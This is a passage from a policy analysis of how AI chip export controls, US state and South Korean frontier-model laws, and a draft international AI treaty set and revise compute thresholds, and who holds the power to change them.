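The 2023 rule also created a lower tier for weaker chips. For some of these, exporters could notify the bureau and wait 25 days instead of applying for a license. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below this tier too.

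| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The lower tier began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring at least 1,600. The H20 scored just over 1% below the first limit. It also had very fast memory, which helps a trained model produce answers quickly, but neither rule measured memory speed.

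Nvidia was following the law, much as drug makers were when they replaced a banned compound with a legal variant. When a limit is published, companies know exactly what they can sell and can design products to fit. AI developers could likewise train models just below a compute threshold.

### Four years of changes

The table lists the main changes to the chip rules, along with one related rule on company ownership.

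| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip limits for China | Tighter |
| January 2023 | Same limits for Macau | Tighter |
| November 2023 | New measures and more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing | Mostly tighter |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
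| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses | Clarification |
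| November 2026 | Controls on remote access and five more countries | Mostly tighter |

#### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week in office. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the bureau wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

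Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and allied governments had protested against. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". But the bureau did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months.

This shortcut caused confusion about a different rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 the bureau said it did (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought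 some of Nvidia's best chips without licenses in the meantime, but administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap.

Commerce also bypassed Congress when it issued the press release. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, so Commerce should have sent it to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, the law Congress used to revoke three appliance standards in 2025. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a repeal and explained how it would use its discretion. GAO agreed that the repeal was not yet final, but found that the order to stop enforcement was final.

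#### The H20 and H200

In April 2025, without first publishing a rule, the government told Nvidia by letter that its H20 chip now needed a license. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses. The government issued the first ones in August.

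The H200 is much more powerful, with a processing score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and the bureau changed its policy on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the limit, so the H200 still needed a license, but the bureau would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming it should deny them.

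The new policy covers chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau says AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, also qualifies. Officials gave no technical reason why 21,000 was a safe level, so they seem to have chosen it to fit chips already on the market.

Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. Buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. These conditions give the government more information, but none of them makes the chips less useful to a military that obtains them.

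#### Remote access

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips across several sites.

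The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The public can comment until 19 January, two months after the rule took effect.

### How long each change took

The next table gives response times for the main changes. For a relaxation, we count from when the restriction began to apply to the product or company.

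| Change | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tighter** | | | |
| First chip limits | April 2021, US lists seven Chinese supercomputing organizations | October 2022 | 18 |
| A800 controlled | November 2022, Nvidia announces it | November 2023 | 12 |
| H20 controlled | November 2023, press reports the design | April 2025 | 17 |
| Remote access controlled | October 2023, BIS describes the problem | November 2026 | 37 |
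| **Looser** | | | |
| Diffusion rule not enforced | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| H20 licensed | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Affiliates rule suspended | September 2025 | November 2025 | 1 |
| H200 policy eased | November 2023, Nvidia announces the chip | January 2026 | 26 |

Three of the four relaxations took four months or less, while the quickest tightening took a year. The starting date for the first chip limits is debatable, because American concern about Chinese supercomputers goes back to at least 2015. The H200 figure also depends heavily on the starting date. The change took just over five weeks if counted from Trump's announcement.

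The legal procedure explains little of this difference. Once officials settled on a text, the 2022 limits took effect within two weeks and most of the 2023 rule within a month. Officials spent most of the response time gathering evidence, agreeing on a measure or dealing with other priorities. Remote access is the clearest example. A commenter warned about it in response to the 2022 rule, and the bureau wrote in 2023 that it shared the concern, but companies could still rent the chips for another three years.

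Loosening the controls was easier partly because it took less work. Officials needed only a press release to abandon the diffusion rule, but closing a loophole required them to define what the next chip might look like. Nvidia also had a strong reason to press for each relaxation because it had a product ready to sell, while no company stood to gain as much from closing a loophole.

China's government also gained influence. The H20 reversal, the suspension of the affiliates rule and the H200 decision all came during or after trade talks in which Beijing could threaten to restrict supplies of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule about six weeks after it took effect. Other governments know that when an agency can change a rule overnight, its government can offer that change in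 negotiations.

### Whether the controls worked

The bureau took a year to control the A800, which gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's large internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. This fits the bureau's argument against long notice periods, though the companies would have bought many of these chips anyway to meet ordinary demand.

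Smuggling is harder to measure. On 3 December 2026 Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached the country. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. The number could be much lower, because newer chips use more power.

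Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them, but that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Even a quickly updated control list has little effect if nobody checks where the items go.

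Relaxing the rules for the H200 also had less effect than supporters or critics expected. Records released by a House committee show that the bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

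China also controlled imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

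Early signs suggest that the November 2026 rule is affecting business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since then. But the rule was only two weeks old when SemiAnalysis made its count, and some of that business may move elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and use foreign data centers to run them.

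### The case for controls and the case for sales

In 2022 the bureau argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made it hard to know where a chip would end up. That difficulty is a good reason to restrict a whole class of chips instead of checking each buyer, and it has not weakened since.

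The same bureau justified the 2026 relaxation by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Administration officials have also argued that sales of older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The 2018 act supports part of this argument, because it treats American technological leadership as essential to national security. It therefore gives officials a legal purpose for either tightening or loosening the rules.

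Nvidia's Huang has long made a similar case, arguing that controls push China to build its own chips and cost American companies revenue they could spend on research. At the December hearing he said that America must win the global AI race and blamed smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

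James's finding that Chinese chips now dominate the domestic market gives Nvidia's argument some support. But Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed the sales, so American controls can't be the only cause of that dominance. And if China wants to replace Nvidia's chips anyway, selling it more of them may help Chinese AI developers without making those developers dependent on Nvidia for long.

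### Nvidia's influence

Companies influenced the controls from the beginning through the advisory committees, and the bureau worked closely with those committees on the 2023 measures. This helped the bureau fix problems that few people outside the industry could have found. For example, the 2022 rule had left several ways to calculate a chip's score, and the 2023 rule defined a single method.

The events of 2025 and 2026 are more troubling because they involved direct access to the president and senior officials. Reuters reports that Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales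 to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

That same month, Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct and then returned. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. These contacts show how close the company was to the administration, but not that it obtained a particular rule in exchange.

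The revenue-sharing terms are the strongest sign that the controls had moved away from their purpose, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous in a weapons laboratory. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, including sales of the H20. Trump raised the share to 25% for the H200, and the administration arranged to collect it as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States.

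The first arrangement was also legally doubtful, since the 2018 act bars fees for license applications and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. But the companies paying had agreed to the terms, and the limits on court review made it hard for anyone else to challenge them. Both the government and Nvidia now had a financial interest in having sales approved, though this was not a simple case of regulatory capture, because the government took a share of the money that Nvidia would surely have preferred to keep.

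The November 2026 rule shows that Nvidia's influence had limits. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. The bureau did not explain this unusual statement, which it made while Congress was investigating Nvidia. The statement suggests that other parts of the government had taken over a decision the bureau normally makes.

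### Congress's options

Members of Congress from both parties have criticized how the administration uses its power. At the December hearing, Senator Warren asked why "our government let him do that", referring to Huang's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

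Two bills would reduce the administration's freedom. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would address smuggling directly but leave licensing decisions to the bureau. The AI Overwatch Act, introduced that December, would give Congress 30 days to review licenses for advanced chips going to China and other rival countries, much as it already reviews large arms sales.

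Under the second bill, the bureau could still tighten a limit overnight but would have to wait before approving a major sale, to give Congress time to object. This would work like a mild anti-backsliding clause, since officials could still loosen the controls after the wait. Congress would still find it difficult to stop a sale, because the president could veto a resolution blocking it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

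## State laws and South Korea: who may change the definition of a frontier model

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with laws on frontier models, all wrote the same compute threshold into their statutes to define which models the law covers. Their agencies can recommend a new threshold but cannot change it, whereas the US export bureau can change a chip limit overnight. South Korea uses the same threshold but put it in a decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the legislature.

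| Law | In force | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it | First official recommendations due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ until 2027 | State agency, by yearly regulation | None needed |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | January 2029 |
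| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | President and cabinet, by decree | None needed |

The threshold, which is ten times the EU's, comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. New York and Illinois count the original training run toward it, plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

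The state laws also have a revenue test. Only "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

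The revenue test makes an outdated threshold less harmful because the main duties fall only on large developers, however many models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a very capable model and avoid those duties.

### California: from regulations to recommendations

SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models within California's Government Operations Agency. From January 2027, the agency would have had to issue regulations each year to "update the definition of a covered model", according to the summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks bills.

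Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was to regulating models by their size and cost, since smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, rather than to who could change the threshold. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept a compute threshold but dropped the power to update it. Earlier drafts had let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue test from $100 million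 to $500 million.

In place of the attorney general's power, the California Department of Technology must report each year on "whether and how to update" the definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's tracking page, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no reports as of 7 August 2026 and lists a deadline every year until 2039.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces some of the criteria for these recommendations. Under these criteria, the department should aim for definitions that let developers find out earlier whether the law covers them, are simple to apply, and can be verified by outsiders. The first two criteria favor compute over tests of ability, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The third favors benchmark scores, which outsiders could check more easily than compute once a model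 was on sale.

Under SB 53, the definition of a frontier model changes only if legislators pass another law. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, is therefore generous in describing SB 53 as "designed to evolve" and presenting the yearly review as a remedy for "scope creep", in which more developers cross a fixed threshold over time. California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a change that the department recommends in January 2027 would probably apply from January 2028. Legislators could make it apply at once, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

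### New York: broad powers over duties, none over the number

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten law is close to California's.

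Legislators introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026, and it became law on 27 March (LegiPlex, 2026). New York took 11 weeks to replace its whole article on frontier models, less time than the European Parliament and Council have to object to a delegated act under the AI Act. But the governor and legislative leaders had already agreed on the changes, and the state's legislature normally meets only from January to June. If a problem came to light in July, it could be half a year before anyone introduced a bill to fix it.

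The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the state's financial regulator "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article". The office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their safety frameworks. These powers are useful, but they don't let the office change the threshold, which is set in the statute. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any "recommended updates".

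The office may still have some influence over whom the law covers. Suppose a small company takes a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that amount. It is unclear from the law's text whether the small company has to count the original training run. A rule that settled the question could bring many companies under the law, or exclude them, without changing the 10²⁶ threshold.

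In September 2026 Hochul suggested going further, saying the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office would probably need a new law to require one, because such a requirement is not a reporting rule. It had only just hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director who had worked in compliance at an AI security company, to oversee the introduction of the existing law. Large developers have to cover the office's costs, so it may be able to grow more easily than an agency that depends on the state budget.

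### Illinois: a later review and fewer powers

Illinois's SB 315 puts the state's emergency management agency in charge, in consultation with the attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. All three laws address a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

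The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in the statute and calls for the agency to provide "recommended updates to this Act, if any", starting in January 2029, two years after the law takes effect. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's central projection, the largest training run would grow about 21-fold in those two years.

The Illinois agency also seems to have less power than New York's office. It can set the form of the disclosure that large developers file and can charge them fees, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, gave it no general power to make rules. A separate February 2026 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a technology department to review the definitions and recommend updates, much as California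 does.

Both states do let officials decide when a federal rule can substitute for part of the state's. New York's office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule only if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and must withdraw approval if the rule no longer meets that test. Illinois applies a similar test and also expects the federal rule to require independent audits. These provisions work like a limited anti-backsliding clause, since officials can simplify compliance but can't use a weak federal rule to lower the standard.

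### South Korea: the threshold in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act requires safety measures for the largest models and leaves the training-compute threshold to the decree. The decree covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ cumulative operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government chose this figure partly to match American practice.

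The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. A chip like Nvidia's H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching that speed would take around 100 billion of them. People confuse the two measures because they use the same abbreviation for both.

To amend a presidential decree, the responsible ministry publishes a draft and normally takes comments for at least 40 days. Government lawyers review the text, the cabinet considers it, and the president signs it. The National Assembly doesn't vote on the decree. Its committees can tell the ministry that a decree conflicts with the act, but the Assembly must pass a new law to overrule the government. Courts can refuse to apply a decree that goes beyond what the act allows.

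The original decree took effect four and a half months after the science ministry issued a draft on 8 September 2025. An amendment that changed only the threshold could well be quicker, since the first decree also had to settle many other questions.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry kept the text largely as drafted after consultation and rejected calls to suspend the obligations. But the ministry promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines, so the threshold number of operations mattered less at first than it seemed to.

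The ministry's third layer of rules, a draft notice on safety, combined the compute threshold with other risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. These criteria could help the ministry exclude large models that pose little danger, but they also make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the rules cover their models.

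The government's power extends beyond the largest models. CSET's translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* lists areas in which AI counts as "high-impact", such as student assessment, and ends with other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", provided they significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The Korean cabinet can therefore regulate a new area of use, which only legislators can do in the EU.

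CCIA (2025), an American trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to define its terms more precisely. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, called compute thresholds "blunt" and preferred oversight based on how systems perform. Both objections concern the content of the rules more than the use of a decree, and a decree makes both problems easier to fix.

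### Who should hold the power

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, argues that legislators should make the definition of a frontier model easy to update, because compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as algorithms improve. An agency with technical staff can follow those changes more closely than a legislature that may return to the subject only once every several years. An argument in Lawfare that preset compute thresholds become outdated also supports easy updating, although it could be a reason not to use such thresholds at all.

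The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took this idea furthest in a model bill that would have given a federal agency full power to change the thresholds. The agency could tighten or loosen the rules quickly. But an administration hostile to the rules could use the same power to raise the threshold until no company was covered, without repealing anything. The record of the chip controls suggests this is a realistic worry.

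Companies have good reasons to want legislators to control the definition. Developers buy chips and power well before a large training run, and they want to know which duties will apply when the model is ready. Legislators also have to defend their decisions in public and at elections. That matters because changing a threshold is more than a technical correction when it can decide whether a company needs a compliance department.

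But a fixed number offers less certainty than it seems to. A company that trains models at 5 × 10²⁵ operations today can be fairly sure that it will cross 10²⁶ if it keeps up with the industry, but it doesn't know whether legislators will have raised the threshold by then. Published projections of future thresholds, which Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU, might give it more certainty.

The industry also may not have gained much from the change to SB 53. The attorney general could have used the lost power to exempt developers as well as to add them. Opponents gained protection against an unexpected tightening, but the threshold will cover more developers every year. That matters little to large companies, which would be covered anyway. Small ones have more reason to regret the change, although the $500 million revenue test spares them the most expensive duties. The amendments that the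 California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes look like a concession to industry, but the loss of an updating power is weak evidence of capture by itself.

One compromise would let an agency change the threshold within limits set by statute, for example between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, after publishing its evidence and taking comments. Any change beyond those limits would need a new law. Developers would know the lowest threshold the agency could set, and the agency could not quietly abolish the rule by raising the threshold until it covered no models.

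### What American courts allow

The US Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so courts limit how much of it Congress can hand to an agency. Under a 1928 test, a law must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law on this ground since 1935.

The Court declined to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much telecom companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress should at least have set a maximum. The Court disagreed 6–3, because the law specified whom the agency should help and let it raise no more money than that required.

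A law that let an agency reset a compute threshold would very likely pass this test if it stated the threshold's purpose. Congress could, for example, tell the agency to cover models whose abilities create a serious risk of mass casualties. A bare grant of "full power" would be riskier. Three justices would have preferred a stricter test. The Court also accepted the commission's use of a private company to run the fund, because the commission kept final authority. An AI agency could similarly rely on a private research group's estimates as long as officials made the decision.

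In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended federal judges' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a term for an agency to define. When it does, judges check only that the agency stayed within its power and had good reasons.

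After *Loper Bright*, legislators who want a flexible threshold need to say so expressly. Suppose a federal law covered models trained with "substantial" computing power but didn't specify who should define the word. If an agency chose 10²⁶ operations, a developer could ask a judge to choose a different reading. If the law instead required the agency to set the number by rule, the developer would have to show that the agency had ignored the law's limits or reasoned badly.

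Courts also expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this major questions doctrine against a climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. An official who used a vague old statute to license frontier models could expect the same objection, whereas updating a number under an express power is much safer.

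A state's own constitution and courts, not these rulings, determine how much its legislature can delegate to a state agency. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because health officials had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The RAISE office would risk a similar challenge if it read its general rulemaking power too broadly. California's courts generally allow delegation if legislators settle the basic policy and give the agency adequate guidance, so the yearly regulations in SB 1047 would probably have been legal. California dropped that design for political reasons, not because a court required it.

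### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, and its members have tried several times since 2025 to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

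In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and their general laws would continue to apply.

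DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the ban could override the three state laws on frontier developers. It might leave parts of them in place. The laws' safety frameworks deal with how companies build and secure models, which seems to count as development, but developers publish their reports on new models when they deploy them. Courts would have to decide whether each duty concerns development or deployment.

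The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation. State laws on frontier models conflict little so far. The three states share a compute threshold, a revenue test and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, though their reporting deadlines differ and only Illinois requires audits. The complaint would be stronger if each legislature updated its threshold separately, because the same model could then count as a frontier model in Illinois but not in California. States that want to keep their laws therefore have a reason to change the threshold together, which would slow each change.

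In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties on developers. Its definition of a frontier model also starts at 10²⁶ operations. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Counting spending would cover laboratories with plenty of money but few customers, which the state laws miss.

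The FRONTIER Act would give the updating power to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a "narrow" power to make rules after public comment, including a power to "increase, by rule" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. Three sets of rules would have 180-day deadlines, including one on the minimum content of safety frameworks.

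The summary mentions only increases to the threshold. If the final text also allows only increases, the official could exempt developers but never add them, which is the opposite of the anti-backsliding clause for appliances. That suits a law meant only for the frontier, but it would be a serious weakness if a cheap model could help build a biological weapon, since lowering the threshold would take an act of Congress.

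The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats then made gains in the November midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. For now the state laws stand, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

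## A draft AI treaty with adjustable limits

A national law can't stop a developer from training the same model in another country. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would limit AI training worldwide and let an international body change the limits, in some cases overnight. The researchers want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

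They argue that such a system would plausibly cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify the agreement. They acknowledge that it would require large sacrifices, because the world would forgo useful AI and the United States would give up its lead. A treaty with much looser limits could use the same procedure, so readers who reject this view of the risk can still learn from it.

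### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states', and exceeding those thresholds only brings extra duties. Developers could give existing models at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

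Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. They chose 10²⁴ because it was slightly below the compute used for strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, and left a margin in case algorithms improved.

A second limit applies to hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days but need two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a modest model quickly, but training a banned one would be impractical.

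Better algorithms would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after the second year to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The EU has to keep updating its threshold as technology progresses, whereas this agreement is meant to stop most of that progress and adjust its limits for the rest.

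### Two versions of the voting rule

The draft exists in two versions with very different voting rules. In the paper's version, an Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. The council appoints a director-general to lead a technical body, which proposes changes to the limits. Either country can veto a proposed change.

The other version is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same compute and chip limits but a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten are elected to represent different regions. Under *Article III* of this version, the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on a change and then decides by a majority of members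 present and voting, with no vetoes.

| | Paper | Book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 countries |
| Emergency change to a limit | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
| Keeping it after 30 days | Both countries must approve | Majority of council members voting |
| Exempting a type of use | Technical body, subject to veto | Two-thirds of the council |
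| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days |
| Amending the main text | Both countries must agree | Every party must accept |

The website's draft also lets the agency extend the 30-day review period for a training run as often as it likes, though a country can appeal against excessive delay.

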